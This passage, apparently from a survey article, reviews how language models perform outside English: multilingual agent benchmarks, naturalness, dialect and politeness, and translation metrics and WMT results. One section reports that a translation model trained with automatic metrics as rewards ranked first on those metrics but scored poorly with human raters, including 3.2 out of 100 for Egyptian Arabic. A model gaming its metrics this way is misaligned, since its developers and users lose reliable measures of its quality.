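Faulty translations could explain some of the drop in the fully translated version. About 19% of the items in retail orders had names that didn't match the catalogue, and retail was the hardest domain for all three models. But the mismatches are unlikely to be the main cause, because Qwen's retail scores were similar in Vietnamese (29%) and Filipino (26%), even though Vietnamese had 820 mismatches and Filipino had only 140. The simulated customers also made serious mistakes more often, in 23% to 31% of fully translated conversations compared with 21% in English, so the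 agents' errors don't account for all of the drop.

Unlike Luo and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues found few argument errors. In the fully translated version, agents skipped a required action or broke a rule about six times each per 100 turns, but made an argument error less than once. One reason is that the test converts translated arguments into the English values before running the tool. Service tasks also use many order numbers, which are the same in every language, and an agent in a conversation can try again after a tool rejects its first attempt.

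### Whether poor translation explains the gap

BabelArena's lower-resource versions might be worse translations. In a sample of the translated texts, quality scores averaged 4.28 out of 5 for high-resource languages, 4.02 for medium and 3.91 for low. But human experts graded the high-resource texts and GPT-5.6 Sol graded the rest, so the gap between high- and low-resource languages could partly reflect how strict each grader was.

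The medium and low groups had the same grader, which makes them easier to compare. Their translation scores differ by only 0.11, yet success fell by 2.8 to 7.1 points between them. Such a small difference in translation quality seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, but it might, because an average barely reflects rare errors, and one wrong product name can make a task impossible.

Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OmnilingualGAIA2*, estimated the effect of such errors. They machine-translated tasks set on a simulated phone, with apps such as email and a calendar, into ten languages, including Turkish, and tested seven models. By pass@3, the lenient measure, the models scored 8.8 to 18.4 points higher in English than their average across the other languages. For Claude Opus 4.7, the researchers had an AI system identify the cause of each failure, and attributed 55% of the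 gap to the model, 35% to translation and 10% to the grading. Five human annotators confirmed 128 of 140 labels, but they saw each label before judging it, which may have made them more likely to agree.

These shares may not apply to BabelArena, which covers different languages and has more thorough checks. But even if translation caused a third of Claude's 6.5-point gap there, about four points would remain.

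Bad translations can be hard to distinguish from model mistakes. In one phone task, the user asks the agent to delete "my contact from the US" but has two such contacts. In all three English attempts, Claude noticed the conflict and asked which one to delete. The request can also mean several contacts in Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, which have no articles and don't have to mark the plural. In those languages, Claude failed all three attempts by deleting both contacts. Caciolai and colleagues count this as a translation fault because the translated sentence is more ambiguous than the original. But real users write ambiguous sentences too, and an agent should ask before deleting anything permanently.

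### How far the tests agree

All four studies found that agents do worse in languages other than English. The studies differ on the size of the gap and on whether agents also become more erratic. The table uses success per attempt for all three tests of longer tasks, because pass@3 would make OmnilingualGAIA2's scores look too high beside the others.

| Test | Comparison | Success per attempt | Pass^3 ÷ Pass^1 |
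|---|---|---|---|
| BabelArena, Claude Opus 4.8 | High- and low-resource languages | 51.3% and 44.8% | 0.67 and 0.66 |
| SEATauBench, three models | English and five languages, fully translated | 62% and 51% | 0.66 and 0.62 |
| OmnilingualGAIA2, Claude Opus 4.7 | English and ten other languages | 71.3% and 57.3% | 0.80 and 0.70 |

BabelArena reports the smallest gap, even though it covers the languages with the least training text. This is likely because its comparison group includes both English and Spanish, and Claude scored about seven points lower in Spanish than in English in OmnilingualGAIA2.

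OmnilingualGAIA2 is the only one of the three in which agents were clearly less consistent outside English. Claude still solved most tasks in at least one of three attempts, but it solved them in all three attempts much less often. Part of this may come from a strict grading rule, which fails an agent for making the wrong number of changes even if it corrects itself and ends with the right result. Breaking this rule accounts for 10.6 points of the 17-point rise in Claude's failure rate, and unsatisfactory written replies account for another 6.2.

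Larger models don't necessarily have a smaller gap between English and other languages. Among four sizes of Qwen 3.5, the English score was 8.1 points above the average for the other languages in the smallest model and 12.7 points above it in the largest. But scores rose in every language, and the average for the other languages went from about 55% of the English score to about 60%, so the relative gap narrowed slightly.

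The amount of training text doesn't fully predict how the languages rank either. Claude succeeded in about 56% of attempts in both German and Turkish, although German has far more text online. Its German score was low mainly because of search tasks, where it succeeded 58% of the time, compared with 68% in Turkish and 75% in Spanish. A few mistranslated search terms seem a more likely cause than a weakness in German that affects mostly searches.

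## Sounding natural and using the right dialect and register

Naturalness is how much a text reads like something a native speaker would write. An agent can cancel the right order and stay in Turkish throughout, yet write sentences that no Turkish speaker would. A sentence can be grammatical and still be one that native speakers avoid. A text can also be natural but have the wrong content, such as a note to a landlord that asks for a repair on the wrong day.

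Naturalness includes using the right register, the style of language that suits a situation. These examples are all grammatical:

- **English-shaped phrasing:** *Ben öğrenciyim ve ben İzmir'de yaşıyorum* ("I am a student and I live in İzmir") repeats *ben* ("I"). English needs the pronoun, but Turkish usually drops it because the word endings already express it.
- **The wrong level of politeness:** *Kombiyi tamir et* ("Repair the boiler") might do for a brother. A landlord should get something like *Kombiyi tamir edebilir misiniz?* ("Could you repair the boiler?"), with the polite form of "you".
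- **The wrong regional variety:** A tenant in Lisbon asks for a note about a broken fridge, and the model writes *geladeira*, the Brazilian word, instead of *frigorífico*.

### How people rated open-ended replies

The largest set of human ratings comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs yearly "shared tasks" in which research teams enter systems for a common test. The 2025 task on multilingual instructions had no valid entries, so the organisers ran 20 popular models themselves. In *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) explain that existing open-ended tests were often translations from English and leaned towards maths and coding. They wanted ordinary requests that would sound native in each language, such as one for a news article about a new shopping complex. They produced 100 questions in four steps:

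1. Three of the researchers wrote a few questions in English. Two models, each shown five of these at random, proposed more, and the researchers checked and edited them. Details that depend on the country or language were left as blanks to fill in, as in "suggest an idiom in {language}".
2. Four models translated the questions and filled in the blanks for 19 other combinations of language, script and country, such as Arabic for Egypt.
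3. A program compared each version with one from Google Translate. It discarded any that had too little text in common with it or were more than 50% longer, because models sometimes answer a question instead of translating it. It also dropped the least similar of the remaining versions, then chose one of the others at random.
4. Native speakers edited the result to make it sound more natural.

The third step favours versions close to Google Translate's, which may be the more literal ones, so how natural the text sounds depends heavily on how thoroughly the native speakers edited it.

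People then rated the replies of 16 models to 46 of the questions in ten languages, 7,360 replies in all. They scored each reply from 1 to 7 for naturalness, instruction following and coherence. For naturalness, a 7 means fluent text that a native speaker might have written, and a 5 means noticeable flaws that don't seriously hinder understanding. A 3 means several grammatical errors, and a 1 means the reply is incomprehensible or in the wrong language. Models also graded the replies, as a test of model judges.

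| Model | Naturalness | Instruction following | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.94 | 6.24 | 6.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.80 | 6.25 | 6.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.74 | 6.06 | 6.08 |
| Qwen3 235B | 5.57 | 6.13 | 5.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.82 | 5.56 | 5.26 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.88 | 4.49 | 4.43 |

All 16 models scored lower for naturalness than for either of the other qualities. The gap between the best and worst models was also widest for naturalness, at 2.1 points, compared with 1.8 for instruction following. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that naturalness is the main limit on how well models write in languages other than English.

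That may be right, but the raters may also just have been stricter about naturalness. They graded only models' replies, so nobody knows what a native speaker's would have scored, and 5.94 may be close to that. The scale also mixes naturalness with grammar. Mistral 7B's 3.88 probably reflects plain errors, while a fluent reply whose only fault is phrasing that follows English might still get a 5 or 6. The scores are averages over ten languages, so they don't show in which languages the models sounded least natural.

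### Summaries of foreign reviews

In the same task, models summarised product and restaurant reviews in 14 languages. In 86% of cases, the summary had to be in a language that none of the reviews were written in. Raters graded 18 summaries per model in each language, and Kocmi and colleagues report results for 17 models in 12 languages.

Naturalness was the lowest of the four scores for 15 of the 17 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best overall, scored 5.84 for naturalness and 6.19 for covering the main points of the reviews. Mistral 7B scored 2.83 and 3.92.

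Summaries lost points for somewhat different reasons than open-ended replies did, often because they were in the wrong language or dialect or contained untranslated quotes from the reviews. The scale for summaries lists foreign words as a reason for a 3. Part of what looks like unnatural writing in the summaries is therefore language confusion, which developers can reduce without making the model's prose more idiomatic.

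### Small models in 2026

WMT (2026) admitted only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The test covers 24 languages and has three parts: answering questions about a passage, summarising, and responding to open-ended requests that call for a helpful and natural reply. *Small models are not yet polyglots* is the organisers' findings paper.

*Task-Preserving Multilingual Instruction Tuning for Open-Ended QA in WMT 2026 MIST* (Sant, Luque and Escolano, 2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B tuned mainly for open-ended requests in ten languages. Its official scores were 91.4 in English, 86.6 in Portuguese, 65.9 in Turkish and 47.8 in Finnish. It averaged 62.4 over all 24 languages, which implies about 54 for the 14 languages the tuning didn't target. In Finnish, it ranked sixth among the seven teams' entries, so other small models did better there.

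Unlike the 2025 ratings, these scores measure the share of a prompt's rules that a reply meets, as decided by a vote of three model judges. A reply in stiff, English-sounding Finnish could therefore score very well.

Scores based on similarity to a reference answer have a related weakness. In *PSK at WMT 2026 MIST*, Pulipaka (2026) compared versions of a 3.35-billion-parameter model on open-ended questions. One version had the best automatic scores, but another did better when Pulipaka checked answers to longer questions by hand.

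### Measuring an English accent

A rater who sees one reply at a time can also miss a repeated quirk. A single English-style passive in a Chinese text may go unnoticed, but one in every paragraph sounds foreign. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) therefore looked at each model's texts as a set and asked whether a group of native speakers could have written them. They chose 3,722 topics that have Wikipedia articles in English, Chinese and French, and had six models with 7 to 12 billion parameters describe each one. They compared the models' vocabulary and syntax with those of the articles.

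For vocabulary, they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two collections of text:

JSD = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

Here P is the distribution of words in the human texts, Q is the distribution in the model's texts, and M is the average of the two. KL(P, M), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the sum over all words of P(word) × log(P(word) ÷ M(word)). With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 if the two collections use each word at the same rate and 1 if they share no words.

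Suppose there are only two words, and people use the first 90% of the time while a model uses each half the time. M is then 70% for the first word and 30% for the second. The two KL terms are about 0.168 and 0.126, and the divergence is the average of those two terms, 0.147, or 14.7%.

The measure of syntax takes three steps:

1. A parser labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on, and links it to the word it depends on. This gives a tree for each sentence.
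2. A program scores the similarity of two trees by counting matching labels, first for single words and then for words together with their neighbours in the tree.
3. The syntactic divergence is the average similarity among human sentences, plus the average among the model's sentences, minus twice the average between the two groups.

If these averages were 0.60, 0.70 and 0.55, the divergence would be 0.60 + 0.70 − 1.10 = 0.20. If the model built its sentences just as people do, all three averages would be about equal and the divergence would be close to zero.

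The table gives the vocabulary results as percentages. The first row compares human texts with other human texts. It isn't zero, partly because those texts cover different topics.

| Writer | English | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 23.1 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 23.3 | 39.0 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8 | 33.3 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 25.3 | 37.1 | 31.2 |

Mistral's English vocabulary was almost as close to that of the human texts as those texts were to each other, but its Chinese vocabulary was much further away. Of the six models, Llama 3.1 was closest to the human texts in Chinese, but the gap was still twice as large as its gap in English.

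Some of this divergence from human writing must be a general machine style rather than English influence, because models also differed from people in English syntax, with divergences of 13.6 to 22.2 compared with 3.5 between human texts. Counting particular patterns gives better evidence of an accent. The table shows how often three such patterns occurred per 40,000 word sequences of the same length.

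| Pattern | Human English | Human Chinese | Llama 3.1's Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjective + "and" + adjective ("blue and white") | 37 | 4 | 22 |
| Pronoun + auxiliary + verb ("he was named") | 175 | 10 | 56 |
| Preposition + determiner + noun + preposition ("at the end of") | 300 | 3 | 22 |

In each case, Llama's Chinese falls between human Chinese and human English. Guo and colleagues picked these patterns because they show the effect, so the counts illustrate the accent but don't measure how much of the divergence it explains.

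Qwen2 wrote less natural Chinese than Llama 3.1, even though it was developed in China and did better on a Chinese knowledge test (about 80% of questions correct, compared with 55%). Its vocabulary and syntax were both further from human writing. Guo and colleagues, who had no access to the training data, suspect that Qwen's developers trained it on more machine-written text. All the models wrote more natural Chinese when the instructions were in Chinese rather than English, but results for French were mixed.

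The researchers also tried to reduce the accent with preference tuning. They took Chinese answers written by people, had a model translate them into English and back, and trained models to prefer the originals. This lowered Llama's syntactic divergence from 12.2 to 9.4 on question answering, without harming its knowledge score. The model's vocabulary hardly changed. In one example, the untuned model ended a story about a ping-pong contest with a literal Chinese version of "the winner was announced", which is grammatical but rare and overly formal. The tuned model wrote that the fastest player won the championship.

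All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. The measures also have not been checked directly against human judgement, because the annotators Guo and colleagues recruited found it hard to judge naturalness from single texts. The WMT25 ratings rely on this kind of judgement, which is a reason to be cautious about them too.

### Dialect

Arabic is particularly hard because its speakers mostly use Modern Standard Arabic for news, contracts and other formal writing, and their own regional dialect for conversation. In Egyptian Arabic, a man might say *ʿāyiz arūḥ dilwaʾti* for "I want to go now". The standard version, *urīdu an adhhaba al-ān*, is correct Arabic, but in a text to a friend it would sound like a news bulletin. A test that only checks whether a reply is in Arabic would accept either sentence.

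The WMT25 translation task required Egyptian Arabic, but Kocmi and colleagues found that models mostly wrote standard Arabic, which lowered their human ratings. The summarisation task also required Egyptian Arabic, and the table gives some models' ratings out of 7, averaged over naturalness, faithfulness, coherence and coverage.

| Model | Egyptian Arabic | Japanese | Korean | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
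| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.57 | 5.44 | 5.74 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.56 | 5.71 | 5.58 | 6.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.31 | 5.96 | 5.51 | 6.54 |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.12 | 5.15 | 5.12 | 6.39 |
| Tower+ 72B | 2.49 | 5.22 | 5.21 | 5.60 |

Of the 17 models, only these three commercial ones scored above 5 in Egyptian Arabic. Dialect is probably part of the reason, but the task had no summaries in Modern Standard Arabic for comparison. Some of the weaker models may have had trouble with Arabic in general, as not all of them were trained for every language in the test.

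Using the standard language isn't always a mistake. Egyptian newspapers normally print news in Modern Standard Arabic, and the WMT25 translation test included news, with an instruction to keep it formal. Within a single conversation, an Egyptian might want standard Arabic for a letter to a bank and dialect for a message to a cousin.

### Politeness

Japanese and Korean verbs mark politeness, so a writer has to choose a level. In Japanese, "eat" is *taberu* between friends and *tabemasu* in polite conversation, while *meshiagaru* shows respect for the person eating. Using *meshiagaru* about one's own lunch sounds comical or arrogant because it honours the speaker. A Korean speaker might ask a friend *bap meogeosseo?* ("have you eaten?") but ask an older colleague *siksa hasyeosseoyo?* The English question is the same in both cases, so translating it or imitating its phrasing doesn't help a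 model choose the right form.

There is little evidence of how often models get this wrong, because general tests mix politeness with other qualities. The WMT25 scale for open-ended replies doesn't mention it. The scale for summaries asks whether the tone and formality are appropriate, but only as part of the naturalness score. Summaries in Japanese and Korean averaged about 5.1 across all 17 models, compared with 5.9 in German. Honorifics may contribute to that gap, but a restaurant summary addresses nobody in particular and gives a model few chances to misuse them. (Kocmi and colleagues call Japanese the most challenging language, although their per-language scores are lower on average in Egyptian Arabic and Czech.)

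According to *Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026), formal or informal voice is one of the four official categories of instruction in the 2026 translation task. But in the paper's own evaluation, a model judge gives a single score that covers register along with other requirements, such as glossary terms and output format. A system could therefore score well overall and still mishandle honorifics.

The right level of politeness is harder to maintain in a conversation because it also has to stay consistent. A Korean reply that switches from polite to casual forms halfway through can seem rude even if each sentence is fine on its own. To test this, researchers would have to tell the model who is speaking to whom and then check which forms it uses over several turns.

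### Who decides what sounds natural

Any measure of naturalness needs a standard, and that standard determines whose language counts as natural. Guo and colleagues use Wikipedia, so a casual message to a friend would score as unnatural because it doesn't read like an encyclopedia. WMT25 specifies a country for each set of open-ended questions, which separates German in Germany from German in Austria but doesn't account for how differently a teenager and a judge in the same country might speak. For summaries, raters only had to be proficient in the language, but they were asked to judge the text by what a native speaker might write.

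Native speakers also disagree about what sounds natural. Some French speakers say *ça fait sens*, modelled on "that makes sense", while others reject it as an anglicism. If half the raters give such a sentence a 7 and the other half a 5, the average of 6 suggests a slight awkwardness that no rater perceived. Reporting the spread of ratings and who the raters were would be more informative.

A chat model should usually choose its dialect and register to suit the user, or the person the user is writing to. If a student in İzmir casually asks for help with a message to her landlord, the model can answer her casually but should make the message polite. When the request leaves the dialect or the relationship unclear and the choice matters, the model can ask.

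Guo and colleagues argue that naturalness shouldn't be the priority in languages where models still perform poorly overall. That is reasonable for someone who needs to understand a tax form, but less so for a learner, who may copy the model's odd phrasing.

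## Translating on request

Translating is easier than conversing in one respect, because the source text supplies the content. When the student in İzmir asks for her note in English, the model doesn't have to decide what to tell the flatmate. But the model has to translate everything in the source text, whereas in conversation it can avoid words it doesn't know. A model may therefore be able to translate into a language but not chat in it, or chat in it but translate badly.

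NLLB, a model from 2022, can only translate, not chat. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes it as an encoder–decoder, in which one part of the network processes the source text and another writes the translation. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) had people rate translations from English into Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal. NLLB scored 75.6 out of 100, higher than the chat models Command A (72.6) and Gemma 3 27B (56.0).

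### Four ways to score a translation

Suppose a human translator's reference for the Turkish sentence *Lütfen kombiyi cumaya kadar tamir edin* is "Please repair the boiler by Friday". A model that writes "Please repair the boiler until Friday" has made an error, but one that writes "Could you fix the boiler by Friday?" has translated it acceptably.

**chrF** measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with the reference. Precision (P) is the share of the translation's strings that also occur in the reference, and recall (R) is the share of the reference's strings that also occur in the translation. The usual version gives recall more weight:

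chrF = 5 × P × R ÷ (4 × P + R)

The full measure uses strings of one to six characters, but the table uses only pairs of letters and ignores spaces and punctuation. The reference has 28 pairs.

| Translation | Pairs | Shared with the reference | P | R | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please repair the boiler until Friday | 31 | 25 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Could you fix the boiler by Friday? | 27 | 16 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

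The wrong translation scores much higher because it shares more wording with the reference. chrF does have one advantage for languages like Turkish: it still gives credit for a word's stem when the suffix is wrong.

**COMET** is a metric that uses a neural network trained on human ratings to predict how people would rate a translation. It takes as input the source, the translation and usually a reference. Since it compares meanings rather than letters, it should treat "fix" and "repair" as equivalent here. Some versions don't need a reference, which makes them easy to use on any text.

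In **Error Span Annotation (ESA)**, a human annotator highlights each error, marks it as minor or major, and then scores the passage from 0 to 100. For the first translation, the annotator might highlight "until" as a major error and give a score of 60. Highlighting the errors first is meant to make the final score less arbitrary.

In **Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM)**, people also mark errors, but they assign each error a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and give no overall score. A translation starts at 0, and a program subtracts a fixed weight for each error. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) gives the standard weights as 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a punctuation error. If "until" is a major error and the translation also has a minor spelling mistake, its score is −5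 − 1 = −6.

### What people and metrics found in 2025

WMT's general translation task is the main yearly comparison of translation systems. In 2025 it included 60 systems. Research teams submitted 36, and the organisers added 24 chat models and online translation services. People rated the best systems in 16 language pairs, using MQM for two of them and ESA for the rest. To make the test harder, the organisers used a program to predict which news, social media and speech texts would be difficult to translate, and kept those.

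The table gives average ESA scores for translations from English. "Human" is a professional translator's version, which the annotators rated along with the others.

| Into | Human | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | Shy-hunyuan-MT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 80.8 | 79.6 | 87.1 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.3 | 79.9 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 70.3 |
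| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 68.0 | 47.8 | 63.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 77.0 | 55.7 | 3.2 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 1.7 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | not rated | 7.7 | 4.8 |

Different people rated each language, so the scores are comparable only within a row. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first or tied for first among the machine systems in 14 of the 16 pairs, and in 10 of those it did at least as well as the human translation. Human translations were in the top group in only six of the 15 pairs that had them. Kocmi and colleagues point out that the human versions didn't go through the rounds of correction that a published book or legal document would, and that annotators may prefer a certain style, so these results don't show that Gemini translates better than a careful professional.

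Automatic metrics gave a very different ranking. They put Shy-hunyuan-MT, a specialised translation model, first in every pair except English to Bhojpuri, while human judges put it clearly below the best systems in most pairs. This is probably because its developers used two automatic metrics, one of them related to COMET, as rewards in training, which trained the model to produce translations that score well on such metrics. When the organisers released the automatic scores early, they warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the scores might favour systems that use such metrics to choose among their own candidate translations.

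Egyptian Arabic is the most extreme case. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on the metrics, but human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100. They penalised systems for writing Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, which the metrics didn't do.

For Bhojpuri and for Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, the organisers used only a variant of chrF for automatic scoring, since nobody has established that trained metrics work for these languages. In Bhojpuri, both this metric and the human annotators ranked Gemini best. Bhojpuri has little digital text, so Gemini's score of 94.9 is good evidence that a strong model can translate into a lower-resource language. The four annotators agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.85 between their scores for the same translations.

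The Maasai result is much harder to interpret. Kocmi and colleagues conclude that the machine translations were largely unusable, and systems often wrote Swahili instead. But the human translation scored only 9.6, and the correlation between annotators was 0.17. Either the human translations were poor or the ratings were unreliable, so Gemini's score of 9.8 is almost no evidence of how well it translates into Maasai.

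The Serbian ratings also had problems, even though the language has far more text. A researcher with translation experience re-marked 40 documents and found that the original annotators had missed words that don't exist in Serbian and highlighted correct passages. Some had marked down whole texts for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, with scores anywhere from 10 to 90. The researcher also counted passages that departed from the English wording but read completely naturally. These made up about 4% of the human translation, 3.5% of Gemini's and around 1% or less of GPT-4.1's. Gemini still made fewer errors than the human translator.

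### How far annotators agree on errors

Almaghout and colleagues at Apple studied how consistently people and models judge translations. They used the WMT25 ratings, an older WMT set with MQM annotations, and their own MQM annotations for 70 language pairs. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B roughly the same guidelines as the human annotators.

They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

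α = 1 − (disagreement observed ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For scores, disagreement is the average squared difference. If two annotators' scores for the same translation typically differ by 10 points, and scores for randomly paired translations by 20, then α is 1 − 10²/20² = 0.75. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value. By convention, researchers want an α of at least 0.667 before they draw even tentative conclusions.

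Nearly all the results were below that threshold, for people as well as models. Almaghout and colleagues note that 0.667 may be unrealistic for such a subjective task, but people also disagreed about where the errors were. On the WMT25 data, two annotators' highlighted errors overlapped with an F1 score of only 0.45, where 1 would mean that every error either annotator marked overlapped with one the other marked. Between models and people, the score was about 0.31. Agreement on minor errors was lower than on major ones, at 0.23 between people and 0.12 to 0.16 between models and people. This is a growing problem because, as translations improve, the ranking of systems depends more on minor errors.

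Models were not always worse annotators than people. Across the 44 combinations of language pair and text type in the WMT25 data, people agreed with each other significantly better than with Gemini 2.5 Flash in 20 and significantly worse in eight. Comparing human annotations with a model's can also help identify a bad set of human annotations. In Hindi and Thai, two rounds of human annotation agreed with each other no better than chance, but Gemini agreed fairly well with only one of them, which suggests that the other was faulty.

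Egyptian Arabic showed the opposite. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic. People consistently gave these zero, so their agreement with each other was above 0.90. The grader models gave them high scores, even though the guidelines explicitly said to give zero for the wrong variety, and so had negative agreement with people. The models mostly ran with little or no reasoning, and stronger ones might do better, but an automatic score for a dialect is worth little until someone has checked that the grader can recognise the dialect.

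### Instructions on how to translate

Users often want more than an accurate translation. The student might ask for an informal note to her flatmate, and a software company may need a German version of a web page with all its formatting codes intact. WMT (2026) added such instructions to the texts in that year's task, covering formal or informal voice, glossaries of required terms, formats such as JSON and HTML, and expressive spellings like "yuhuuuuuu". Ignoring an instruction counted as a translation error. The task covered 23 language pairs, and the organisers planned to have people rate all the systems instead of first using metrics to eliminate the weaker ones.

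*In the Blind* (2026), which describes an entry in this task, recalculates some results from the released ratings. Annotators marked 561,481 errors, about half of them major, in the output of 48 systems. Across the 16 language pairs the paper covers, translations that people wrote from scratch had the highest average score. But only six of those pairs included human translations, so their average covers fewer languages than the machine systems' averages.

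Machine translations that people had corrected ranked eighth when every passage counted equally, but second when every document did. A spoken document was a single passage, while a software document could have up to 37, so counting documents equally gave speech more weight. Speech and social media were also harder to translate. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on documents with only text and 74.7 on those with video or screenshots.

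The entry itself shows that metrics were still misleading in 2026. Its developers collected translations from many models and used automatic metrics to choose the best one for each document. When the chosen translation came from GPT-5.5 or Gemini, it scored within about two points of the six strongest systems in the task. When it came from a smaller open model, as it did for about a third of passages, it scored 14 to 17 points behind them. Gemini scored about the same on both groups of passages, so the gap wasn't due to harder texts.

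The released ratings record whether an error was minor or major but not what kind it was, so they can't show how often systems broke an instruction. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *IFMTBench*, measured this separately, in Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Their benchmark has 4,506 requests with one constraint and 2,838 with several. Some constraints are pass-or-fail, such as using a glossary term or keeping a JSON file valid. A model judge grades the others, which are style and consistency with background information, from 0 to 5, and a program converts the grade to a scale from 0 to 1. The score for a request is

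score = (product of the pass-or-fail results) × (average of the graded results).

Suppose a company wants a web page translated into formal German, with the HTML intact and "boiler" translated as *Therme*. A translation that does both and gets 4 out of 5 for style scores 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. If it uses another word for "boiler", it scores 1 × 0 × 0.8 = 0, whereas a simple average would give it 0.6. A program first checks for the exact glossary term, and a model judge then reviews the failures so that a correctly inflected form doesn't count as a mistake.

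The table shows this score in percent, translation quality measured by the trained metric xCOMET, and the score on IFEval, the English test of general constraints.

| Model | One constraint | Several constraints | xCOMET, one constraint | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0 | 84.5 | 83.3 | 96.3 |
| Hy-MT2 7B | 89.7 | 72.7 | 84.3 | 86.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.0 | 72.6 | 83.6 | 93.2 |
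| Qwen3.5 27B | 82.5 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 40.9 | 7.5 | 70.2 | 55.1 |

On IFMTBench, Hy-MT2, a model specialised for translation, followed single constraints better than Gemma 4, which is over four times its size, but it scored seven points lower on IFEval. Following instructions while translating is therefore partly a separate skill from following them in general. Among the top models, rankings on the two benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.67. However, Tencent developed both IFMTBench and Hy-MT2, so the test may suit its own model.

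Translation quality is also a poor guide to whether a model will follow a format or glossary. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models, quality rose by 12 points and compliance with single constraints by 42. A small model can produce a decent translation and still break the file it belongs in. Models had the most trouble with glossaries and structured formats, but they almost always left code untranslated when told to. None of the seven languages is lower-resource, so the results don't show whether these abilities carry over to Bhojpuri or even Turkish.

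### The Last Translation Benchmark

General scores become less useful as translations improve. If one translation gets 86 and another gets 90, a reader can't tell what is wrong with either. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) replaced such scores with specific questions in the Last Translation Benchmark, which has 3,456 inputs in 109 languages. Volunteers wrote the inputs between May and September 2026, along with rules describing the mistakes a translation must avoid.

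One input to be translated into Czech is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine, but these nurses must be men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used *sestry*, the plural of *sestra*. The human translator used *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers. Under the rule for this input, the translation must not use *sestra* or a similar word.

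Each input went through the following steps:

1. A contributor wrote the input and a correct translation.
2. Up to ten systems translated the input, and the contributor wrote rules based on their mistakes.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked every translation against every rule. The input qualified only if the human translation passed and all but two of the ten systems failed at least one rule.
4. Another contributor who knew both languages checked that the input was fair and that the mistakes mattered.

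A model's pass rate is the share of inputs on which its translation obeys all the rules. Because the volunteers kept only inputs that most systems got wrong, pass rates do not estimate everyday translation quality. A model that passes 10% of these inputs may well translate 95% of ordinary emails correctly. The selection also lowers the pass rates of the systems that contributors were trying to defeat, which include every system in the table below.

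The results come from a subset of 911 text inputs that the researchers chose partly for their difficulty. Gemma 4 gave the scores in the first two columns, checking whether the translations followed the rules for the first and grading general quality without the rules for the second. The last column shows scores from a version of COMET that uses no reference translation. All scores run from 0 to 100.

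| Translator | Passes all rules | General quality | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contributor | 99.1 | 78.3 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | 83.3 | 64.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.4 | 87.2 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.7 | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.3 | 77.4 | 66.7 |
| Google Translate | 2.9 | 61.9 | 69.8 |

COMET ranks these six translators in exactly the reverse order of their scores on the rules. The human translations score high on the rules by design, since the same person wrote both. To check whether the human translations were better, 22 annotators rated translations of 317 sampled inputs. Without seeing the rules, they gave the human translations 81.4 and Gemini's 77.0. After they saw the rules, the gap grew from about 4 points to 23, so they had evidently overlooked or forgiven some of the mistakes at first.

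The rules also make automatic grading more dependable. Rankings based on them had an average Kendall's tau of 0.91 with the human rankings, compared with 0.35 for general grading by models and 0.16 for metrics, though people rated only seven translators. A grader that on its own would miss the nurses' sex can easily check for the word *sestra*. But the rules cover only the mistakes their writers anticipated, so a translation can pass and still be clumsy or wrong elsewhere.

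Models could usually produce the right translation once they knew what to watch for. When the researchers included the rules in the prompt, the average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%, partly because some rules practically state the answer. But when models first wrote their own rules, the rate reached only 12.9%, so much of the difficulty lies in noticing that a sentence contains a trap.

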